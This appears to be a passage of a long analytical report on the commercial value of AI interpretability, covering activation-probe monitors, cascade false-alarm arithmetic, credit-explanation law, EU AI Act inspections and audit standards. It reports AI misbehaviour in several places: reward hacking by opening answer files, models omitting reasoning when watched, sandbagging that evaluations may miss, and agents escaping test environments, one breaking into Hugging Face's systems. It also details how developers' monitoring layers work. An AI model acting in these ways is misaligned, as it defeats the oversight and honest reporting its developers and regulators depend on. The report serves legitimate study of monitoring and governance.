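This is better evidence for the second premise than most interpretability results, because the comparison is with a method that companies use. However, the language models in the test had only written instructions, and the team did not train a small text classifier on the same examples to use in place of the probe. Such a classifier would need more compute than a probe because it would have to process the text itself, but it might still need far less than Flash.

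### Private data and cheating agents

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, did make that comparison. It wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages to its AI agents before other systems processed them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the detector the two companies built. They could not train it on customers' private data, so they used artificial examples and hoped the detector would also work on real messages in English and Japanese.

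The detector reads the activations of a sidecar model, a small model that works alongside the main one. Goodfire chose Llama 3.1 8B. These activations have to be computed specially for every message, which adds a cost, so the saving is smaller than Google's. Goodfire reports that the detector cost a tenth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Goodfire's customer page puts the lower end of the saving at 15-fold instead of tenfold.

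The most interesting result compares two uses of the same small model. When Goodfire asked Llama to find the private data, it had an F1 score of 51%. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are right, and recall R, the share of private items the detector finds:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

When Goodfire read Llama's activations instead, the score was 96%. The activations held information about which words were private that Llama did not give when asked.

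But Goodfire also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to do the task directly from the text. DeBERTa found as many private items as the best probe when Goodfire counted only exact matches, and more when partial matches also counted. Goodfire writes of using probes, "For some contexts, you shouldn't!" The remaining argument for probes is flexibility. A company that already runs the sidecar can add a probe for another kind of data with almost no overhead and without affecting the existing probes, whereas a trained classifier needs more training or a second copy. That helps a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but it would not be enough reason to choose probes for a single rule.

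Goodfire's newer monitors look for misconduct by the model instead of the user. One example is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, such as by opening a file of answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reported a clear signal of this behaviour in the activations, and probes that detect it quickly enough to use while an agent is working. In October, Goodfire brought its monitors to Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Because Baseten runs the models, it has their activations, so its customers can use such a monitor without training a model or renting one from a frontier developer.

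### Rare events and the second stage

Monitors mostly look for rare events, so even a good detector's alarms are mostly false. Suppose a detector catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of good ones, and a company runs it on a million sessions, 1,000 of which are bad. The detector catches 940 of the bad sessions but also flags about 86,900 good ones, so only about one alarm in 93 is real.

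The share of alarms that are real is

share = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is the share of bad sessions the detector catches, f is the share of good sessions it wrongly flags, and π is the share of all sessions that are bad. When π is tiny, f matters much more than r. Catching every bad session would add only 60 real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 8.7% to about 0.09%.

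A company that blocked every flagged session would therefore turn away nearly 87,000 innocent users to stop 940 bad sessions. The same detector is useful as the first stage of a cascade, where it clears 91% of sessions at almost no cost and leaves about 87,900 for a language model to read. If the language model detects 90% of the bad sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, the company ends up with 846 true alarms and about 870 false ones, for less than a tenth of the cost of having the language model read every session.

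The arithmetic underestimates false alarms because it assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. When the probe flags a harmless session, the language model will often flag it too. The second stage also cannot recover the 60 bad sessions that the probe missed. The company can lower the probe's threshold to catch more of them, but then the language model has to process more sessions.

Anthropic has built probes into its safeguards against dangerous requests. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screened Claude's inputs and outputs, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points in a 2025 study. Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) combines linear probes with a separate classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more computation. Anthropic reports that this takes a fortieth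 of the computation of a classifier that reads every exchange in full, with a refusal rate of 0.05%. Part of the saving comes from screening in stages, which would have helped even without probes. Booth also reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, 2026) that Anthropic uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring of its own agents. A language model then reviews the flagged activity, and agents investigate after that. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear to the next layer. In the example above, the language model would read another 45,600 sessions, which would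 raise its bill by half and catch, on average, three of the 60 missed cases. This is an expensive way to catch missed cases, but it lets the company learn what its probes overlook.

NDTV Profit reports that traffic from OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the language model because of the probes' sensitivity. This probably means the probes would flag too much of that traffic to be worth running. OpenAI uses the more expensive language model for all traffic in the parts of the company where a missed incident could be most serious.

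### How much understanding a monitor needs

A linear probe consists of one direction in the activations and a threshold, which is about the least that could count as knowledge of internals. Google's improvements to its probe required no deeper knowledge. The team fixed the problem with long inputs by reasoning about averages and maximums, and the same reasoning would apply to any long list of scores. It also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, try about 2,500 designs. The search closed roughly half of the gap between an existing type of probe and the best possible result, and its final design did about as well as the team's handmade one.

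Tools meant to give more understanding of a model have mostly made worse monitors. A probe trained on a few sparse autoencoder features should be easier to check than one trained on raw activations, since people can name what the features stand for. But in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes on raw activations were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially for kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Another 2025 study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on more than a hundred datasets, including ones with little data or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for the features.

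One likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder approximates the activations with a fixed set of features, so a probe on those features lacks any information they don't capture. A probe on the raw activations can use any direction, including one that no feature matches.

The main exception is Rakuten's detector, where Goodfire found, to its surprise, that probes on sparse autoencoder features carried over from artificial to real messages much better than probes on raw activations. Goodfire suggests this may have happened because its training data differed more from real data than in earlier studies, its autoencoder had fewer features relative to the size of the activations, and the detector had to judge single tokens instead of whole requests. Japanese may also have mattered, since Llama handles it less well than English, and the features had no advantage on English data alone. Goodfire says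 these explanations are guesses, and the comparison is its own, made while selling interpretability. Still, many companies cannot train on their customers' data, and features learned from huge amounts of unlabelled text may be less likely to pick up the quirks of a small artificial dataset.

When Nanda explained his DeepMind team's turn to "pragmatic" interpretability later in 2025, he argued that researchers should try the simplest method first, including methods that don't look inside the model. Four of the seven people who wrote about the Gemini probes, including Nanda, had also co-written the negative results on sparse autoencoders. Within a year of those results, the same group was contributing to a monitor in one of Google's main products using probes, a technique from 2016. This change of direction counts against the idea that deeper understanding brings commercial value sooner, and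 suggests that a shallow reading of activations can be worth money.

*Rogue AI agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, leaves open whether activation probes that anticipate an agent's risky actions partly pick up evidence already in the text the agent has read. If they do, a good enough reader of the transcript could find the same evidence, and the probe's advantage would be that it is cheaper to run. DeBERTa's results on private data fit this explanation, since a person's address appears in the message, where any detector could find it.

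Reward hacking could be different, because a probe might detect an intention that the transcript doesn't contain. Booth reports that models can leave things out of their written reasoning when they suspect someone is watching. Spending more on reading transcripts would not reveal what was left out. Showing that probes have this advantage would require cases in which the probe was right and a capable reader with the full transcript was wrong.

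### Whether cheaper monitoring wins customers

A frontier developer can save at most what it would otherwise have spent on monitoring. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. If a rival still had that overhead and Anthropic had none, Anthropic's advantage would equal a little under two months of the fourfold yearly fall in costs that Amodei described. That is a meaningful sum for a company with billions in revenue, and Anthropic could keep it as profit or use it to lower prices, though customers would not notice where the saving came from. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use probes, so probably none of them gains much on the others.

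Users notice when a monitor blocks them by mistake. Going by Anthropic's refusal rates, its first classifiers would have blocked about 3,800 more requests per million than Claude would have refused without them, while the newer system blocks about 500. Most people would never be blocked by either, but a security firm that asks sensitive questions all day would be, and it might well move to the developer whose model refuses less often. The probe is only one part of this better product, though, and the gain comes from the whole system. Google's results also show that probes do not reduce every kind of false alarm.

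For Goodfire, monitoring is a product rather than an expense. Rakuten, a large company, has put such a detector into use. But neither Rakuten nor Baseten's customers need a frontier developer for this, because the method works on models anyone can download. If anything, it makes those models more attractive, because a business that runs one can attach any monitor it likes. A frontier developer could sell monitors that read its own model's activations, which no outside company could offer. These would compete with detectors like Rakuten's, which runs on a small open model and works regardless of which model writes the answers.

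## Customers who may pay for explanations

Rakuten wanted a detector that finds phone numbers, and it loses little if nobody can explain why the detector works. But in mortgage assessment, Amodei wrote, developers' inability to see inside their models is "literally a legal blocker", because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. If he is right, interpretability could let one developer enter a market that stays closed to the others, though that depends on what kind of explanation the law requires.

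### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains, offer to supply them if the applicant asks within 60 days. The reasons must be specific, so a lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

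*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on its regulation, requires that a lender's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must name that factor even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. The bureau thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

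American law therefore requires lenders to state accurately which facts mattered, and very little else. A lender could comply using a formula that nobody understands, as long as the lender can work out which inputs lowered the score.

The bureau's position was once closer to Amodei's description. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned them against picking a reason from a standard checklist when the true reason was something else. Its director at the time, Rohit Chopra, said, "There is no special exemption for artificial intelligence," in a statement quoted in The Financial Brand's *Banks: Be Prepared to Explain ‘Explainability’ of AI*.

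The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, which the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025, within weeks of Amodei's essay. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not rely on the documents in the meantime. The withdrawal did not change the act, the regulation or the official commentary, and refused applicants can still sue. A National Consumer Law Center article for consumer lawyers explains how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC 2025). Lenders have the same duty as before, but less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it in the way the circulars described.

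### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a woman with an income of $6,000 a month applies for a mortgage. She already pays $2,700 a month on other debts, or 45% of her income. The lender uses a scorecard, a simple model that adds up points for each factor, and applicants need 180 points to pass. These numbers are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average among applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
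|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments relative to income | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Savings | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | 60 |

One method allowed by the bureau's commentary is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed and report the factors on which she fell furthest behind. The notice would list her debts, her late payments and perhaps her time in her job. This list of input factors satisfies the American rule.

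The list does not tell her what to do next. Suppose the scorecard gives 80 points to anyone whose debt payments are at most 25% of income. If she cut her payments to $1,500 a month, she would gain 60 points and reach exactly 180. Most applicants would find this information more useful than the list. The lender can read it off the scorecard, but American law does not require the lender to provide it.

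Suppose a frontier language model makes the decision instead. It reads the whole file, including pay slips, bank statements and letters, and recommends refusal. There is no list of scored factors, so the lender has to find out which facts the model relied on.

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model, but its answer may be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1. A lender that passed on such an explanation could be giving a false reason, which the regulation forbids.

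A more reliable way is to change the facts in the file and run the model again. Suppose the model gives a typical successful applicant a score of 180. Substituting our applicant's debts lowers the score to 150, and adding her late payments lowers it to 120. In the opposite order, the late payments lower it only to 170, and the debts then lower it by 50. The two factors interact, so their apparent importance depends on the order. The Shapley value of a factor is its average effect over all orders. Here it is 40 for the debts and 20 for the late payments, which add up to the whole gap of 60.

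An exact calculation for n factors needs 2ⁿ versions of the file. Eight factors need 256 runs, which would cost $2.56 at a cent each. Twenty would need over a million runs and cost about $10,500, so a lender would estimate the values from a sample. A few dollars is trivial for a mortgage, but not for a small purchase on credit.

Companies already sell explanations of this general kind for machine-learning models. Zest AI's *Model Explainability Reexplained* (2025) describes how the company derives reasons for refusal from each input's contribution to the score. The paper reports that an experiment by Zest confirmed the reasons were accurate, but Zest sells the product it was testing. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends that lenders check how reliable a technique is in the setting where they use it. Such checks matter because two techniques, or two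 choices of "typical applicant", can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

The third kind of explanation is a trace of the model's features. An attribution graph might show features for heavy debt and irregular income activating a feature for likely default. In principle, this could show whether the model actually used the reason on the notice, but attribution graphs often fail to explain even short prompts, and a mortgage file can run to hundreds of pages. The lender would also have to translate the trace into terms the applicant recognises, such as "debt relative to income", and would end up with the list of factors again.

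A trace could be more valuable to the lender's lawyers. A model can infer an applicant's ethnicity from a name or neighbourhood even if the lender has removed ethnicity from the form, and the activations might reveal this. But the lender can look for discrimination without examining the activations, by swapping the names on otherwise identical files and comparing the results. It may also not want a trace to exist, since a refused applicant's lawyer could ask to see it.

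### What European law requires

European law requires more. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted such decisions broadly. According to Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, an automated credit score counts as such a decision if the company using the score "draws strongly" on it.

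In the Court's next case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer's creditworthiness as insufficient. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ Judgement on Credit Scoring*.

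In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court also ruled that a company can't meet the test by simply handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might meet it by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

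In the example of the refused mortgage, the sentence about cutting debt payments to $1,500 comes close to what the Court described. The bare list probably falls short, since it would show the applicant which data counted but not how. A complete trace of features seems like the kind of detailed, step-by-step description that the Court rejected. A short summary of the trace might meet the Court's standard, but a lender can produce an equally good summary by rerunning the model with different facts.

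The EU's AI Act adds two further provisions for high-risk systems, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret the output. This provision comes closest to creating a market for interpretability, because it governs what a developer owes a business customer. But a provider can meet much of this requirement by supplying written instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known weaknesses.

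Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it matters mainly when a human makes the final decision using the system's output. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. This is close to the Court's standard, and neither standard requires examining the model's internals.

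The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the EU amended the act shortly before then. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment postpones the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 13 is among the postponed duties. It is less clear when a refused borrower can first use Article 86, which applies only to high-risk systems but is in a different chapter of the act.

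### Whether the language model has to decide

A lender can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the scorecard for decisions and using the language model for paperwork, such as extracting income from pay slips, pointing out missing documents and drafting the letter to the applicant. Under the CFPB's commentary, if an applicant fails the scorecard, the reasons she is given must come from the scorecard. If she passes it and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must relate to what the employee reviewed.

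Even with this division, the model can affect the decision. If it misreads a pay slip, the notice will correctly give income as the deciding factor, but the income figure will be wrong. If it summarises the file for an employee, its choice of facts affects a decision that is officially the employee's. But a lender can deal with both problems by checking the documents, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

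A language model's main advantage over a scorecard is that it can use information that doesn't fit on a form, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment. But a lender could use the model to turn the letter into a named factor, such as "months unemployed because of illness", and add that to the scorecard. The lender would keep much of the extra information and could still name every factor in its decision.

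An explanation of the language model's decision is worth at most what the model adds to the simpler system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lender makes 10,000 loans a year, 1% of borrowers default, and each default costs $50,000, for a total loss of $5 million. If the language model prevented a tenth of those defaults, it would save $500,000 a year, and the lender would pay at most that much for the model and its explanations together.

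Another obstacle, specific to mortgages in the United States, is that many lenders sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that use their own automated systems to decide which loans qualify. Explaining a language model's decision would not change what those systems accept.

Amodei was right that a lender cannot lawfully use a model to deny people credit if it cannot state the reasons for the denial. But lenders have several ways to provide those reasons, and the simplest is to use a different model.

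### Bank supervisors

Bank supervisors also want to know whether a bank's models are sound. American supervisors replaced their main guidance on this in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, still discusses checking whether a model is conceptually sound and comparing its predictions with what happened. For a scorecard, a bank can do these checks with documents and test results. But the guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

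The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examining how banks use generative AI and AI agents, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions (OCC, 2026). According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners can score a system's explainability by whether they can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties such as refusal notices. The OCC's example of real-time credit decisions is in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting is one tier below. So a bank that leaves the decision to an employee or a scorecard can expect somewhat less scrutiny.

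Explainability is one of several factors in this framework. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists others, including how easily the bank can reverse a decision and how much the system does without human approval. Banks would also do well to keep logs of what an agent read and did, so that they can reconstruct its significant actions. Any careful operator can keep such logs. The framework creates no new legal duties, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that banks' existing obligations stay the same.

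Banks are cautious about language models, and Central Banking's *Ex-OCC chief urges new approach to AI explainability* describes explainability as one of the biggest hurdles to their use. Michael Hsu, the former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to concentrate on explaining decisions. Reuters reported in October 2026 that US regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

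This caution supports Amodei's argument better than the mortgage rules do. A compliance committee can reject a model that no law forbids, and a developer with convincing evidence about its model might persuade the committee to accept it. If the bank rents the model, it remains accountable for how it uses the model, but only the developer could supply evidence from the model's internals. For now, though, supervisors are asking about logs, permissions and human approval, which a rival can provide without interpretability research.

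### Medical devices

Medical device regulators have accepted opaque models for years. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most for reading medical images, mainly on evidence of how they perform. In transparency principles published in 2024, the agency and its British and Canadian counterparts advised manufacturers to communicate such a device's intended use, its performance and, "when available", its logic.

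Explanations can save companies that sell software for doctors the cost and delay of getting a product authorised. American law exempts some of this software from device regulation if it meets several conditions, including that a doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. But doctors check a recommendation against the patient's data and published medical evidence, so a developer would meet the review condition with accurate references. A list of the features active inside the model would mean little to them. Interpretability might help indirectly, by reducing invented references.

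### Scientists

Scientists are the customers most likely to pay for understanding itself. Amodei points out that AI has become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences without giving biologists much insight into the patterns it uses. A biologist who wants to know why a mutation is harmful gains little from a correct prediction alone. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, worked with Goodfire to study Evo 2, Arc's model of DNA. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found features that correspond to known biological structures, such as the boundaries between a gene's protein-coding and non-coding parts, which the model had learned from unlabelled sequences. Finding known structures is a good check on the method, but discovering new ones would be worth more. Patrick Hsu, Arc's co-founder, says in SVDaily that Goodfire's tools extracted "novel biological concepts"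 that are speeding up its research, though the remark comes from Goodfire's announcement of a $50 million funding round in which Anthropic invested. The buyer here is a research institute with its own openly available model, and the seller is an interpretability company, so the example shows some demand for understanding but no advantage for a frontier developer.

### Ordinary business buyers

Most of a frontier developer's business customers buy help with programming, documents or customer service, and no law requires them to explain each output. Several surveys have asked such companies how they choose models. The best-known surveys come from investors in AI companies and predate the models of 2026.

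Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 600 corporate technology buyers in 2024. As reasons for switching models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. Each figure could be off by about four percentage points, so the ranking is unreliable. "Security and safety" also combines different concerns. A company worried about leaks of customer data wants encryption and a good contract, and understanding the model's internals tells it nothing about either.

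In a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, Menlo found that 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. It concluded that companies switch mainly for better performance and rarely for a lower price. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and led the $50 million funding round for Goodfire, an interpretability company. It therefore had a strong incentive to report demand for interpretability, but did not list it among the leading reasons for switching.

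Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that security and cost had become more important to them relative to accuracy and reliability. One buyer said all the models now did most tasks well enough, so price mattered more. The survey's findings conflict with Menlo's conclusion about price, and both firms have a stake in the answer.

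In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 40% of companies named explainability as a key risk of generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce that risk. The gap suggests that many companies would like explanations but far fewer would pay for them, though it may partly exist because there was hardly anything to buy in 2024.

In December 2025 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, made the broader argument to WIRED that the market would reward safe AI. She argued that businesses build their daily work around a model, so they will choose the one that makes up less and produces less harmful content. She compared Anthropic's openness about its models' faults to a car maker publishing crash tests.

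The argument is plausible, and Anthropic's growth is consistent with it. But much of that growth came from programmers, who can see within minutes whether the code works. Programmers who prefer Claude because its code works are paying for performance, and sales figures can't reliably show how many customers chose Anthropic because they thought it was safer.

The comparison with crash tests also weakens the case that buyers will pay for understanding. A crash test treats the car as a black box. Engineers drive it into a wall and measure what happens to the dummies. Buyers pay for a good rating, though few could explain how the front of the car absorbs the impact. The manufacturer's engineers need to understand this, and that knowledge helps them build a safer car at lower cost. If interpretability plays the same role in AI, developers will earn money from it only by making models more reliable,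 and it will have to compete with every other way of doing that.

VentureBeat is more optimistic, suggesting that interpretability could set a developer apart by cutting its customers' debugging and auditing costs, but it gives no figures. In the same article, Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor calls interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making models behave safely. He points out that many effective protections, such as filtering a model's answers, work without examining its internals, and that people judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions.

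Kapoor's test is hard to apply when errors are rare and very costly. If a model makes an error with probability p on each case, the chance that it passes n independent test cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a buyer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≈ 3/p

To show that the error rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the buyer needs about 300,000 test cases without a single error. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each one, the checking takes 50,000 hours, or around 25 years of full-time work. The result would hold only for cases like those in the test.

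Amodei's commercial argument is strongest here. He wrote that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical settings because "a small number of mistakes could be very harmful", and that interpretability could help set bounds on the possible errors. A hospital or a payments company might pay a great deal for evidence from inside the model that a certain kind of error will not happen, since it can't practically gather that evidence by testing. But no developer can yet offer such a guarantee. That would require a nearly complete account of how the model behaves in the relevant cases, and Nanda doubts that researchers can be sure of having one. Until then, the hospital can have a person check each answer or limit what the model is allowed to do.

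## Regulators, auditors, insurers and government buyers

A hospital can protect itself by checking each answer a model gives, but regulators and insurers can't, because they deal with harm to people who never chose the model. Regulators can, however, keep a model off the market, and insurers can refuse to cover the damage it causes. If either required evidence from a model's internals, a developer that already had that evidence could enter a market before its rivals.

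### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments that developers can sign. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

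The code's signatories promise to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, such as question sets, benchmarks, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people do harmful things. This list of examples is open-ended but doesn't include interpretability. Under the code, evaluation teams, including outside ones, should have access to activations and gradients "as appropriate", so evidence from internals is optional. The code also lists a lack of explainability as one possible source of risk, which developers have to consider but don't have to remove.

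The definition of "state of the art" could change this, because the term means the forefront of research, beyond what is already best practice. If Anthropic showed that scanning activations reliably caught deception that other tests missed, scanning would arguably become state of the art, and every signatory would have to adopt it or something equally good. Anthropic would be ahead only until the others had built their own scanners or an equivalent.

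The code's safety margin could also favor developers who understand their models' internals. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they have to allow for uncertainty in their own tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer scores a risk from 0 to 100 and treats anything above 60 as unacceptable. If its tests could be wrong by 15 points, it has to hold back any model that scores above 45. If evidence from internals cut the uncertainty to 5 points, it could release a model that scored 55, while a rival with a similar model and 15 points of uncertainty would first have to add safeguards.

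But the code doesn't set the size of the margin or say what evidence would justify a smaller one. Each developer proposes its own and defends it to the Commission's AI Office. A rival with weaker evidence could also choose a small margin, and unless the AI Office objected, the developer with better evidence would have no advantage.

### What Europe can inspect

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers if those fail.

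The European Commission can examine a model directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access it may request, including the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. This access can match what the developer gives its own employees, and it appears to cover reading activations and steering. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the inspectors did. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

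*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that most external assessments can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, illustrates this limitation with a 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 by the evaluation organisation METR. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning it might not have noticed if the model had deliberately done badly. Uuk argues that evaluators need access to the model's internal reasoning to detect this.

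When a regulator uses its power to look inside a model, the developer has to provide access but does not have to understand the model, and the Commission can appoint its own experts to do the analysis. This could create business for interpretability companies. However, under the regulation the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, so a company such as Goodfire, which sells to AI developers, might be at a disadvantage.

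So far the Commission has asked questions, beginning with formal requests on 29 August about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

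In one of the November questions, the Commission asks about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Transcripts reveal less when a model writes down less of its reasoning, but probes read the model's internals and don't depend on what it writes. If the Commission demanded proof that developers can still monitor their models, those with well-tested probes could provide it more easily than those that rely on transcripts. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already use probes, so this would mainly hurt smaller developers.

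The AI Act may not cover all of these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before release. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that legal experts doubt the Act applies to the incidents, but that a Commission official thinks it can if a model breaks out and affects the EU market.

The next step may be evaluators who work inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The suggested access includes unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records. This list, which is only illustrative, does not include activations either. An embedded evaluator who wanted to use activations would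 probably rely on the developer's own tools, and a developer with good tools could make its case more convincingly.

### American laws and their auditors

In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued against requiring companies to scan their models' internals because the practice was so undeveloped that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". Instead, he wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. A mandate to scan might have given Anthropic a head start, so his argument was not obviously self-serving.

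That September, California adopted the general idea in SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must cover topics such as risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the danger that a model might evade oversight inside the company. The law does not require developers to say how they use interpretability, the part Amodei had singled out.

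A developer can voluntarily include interpretability work in its framework, but the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow that framework. A company that promises to scan every model for deception therefore takes on an obligation that competitors avoid if they make no such promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor can easily confirm that a developer ran a promised scan of a model's internals, but it is much harder to tell whether the scan would have found anything. Financial auditors work from accounting standards that took decades to develop, and no comparable standards exist for reading activations.

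One possible standard would build on Anthropic's 2025 exercise, in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and other teams tried to find it. An auditor could plant different faults in copies of a model and count how many the developer's tools detect. If the tools find all 20 of 20 planted faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that they detect at least 86% of such faults. Finding all 60 of 60 would raise that lower bound to about 95%. The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and faults inserted on purpose may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Auditors could still use the score to compare developers, and a company with a high score could advertise it. The auditor could also score questioning the model alone, to see whether scanning its activations detects more faults.

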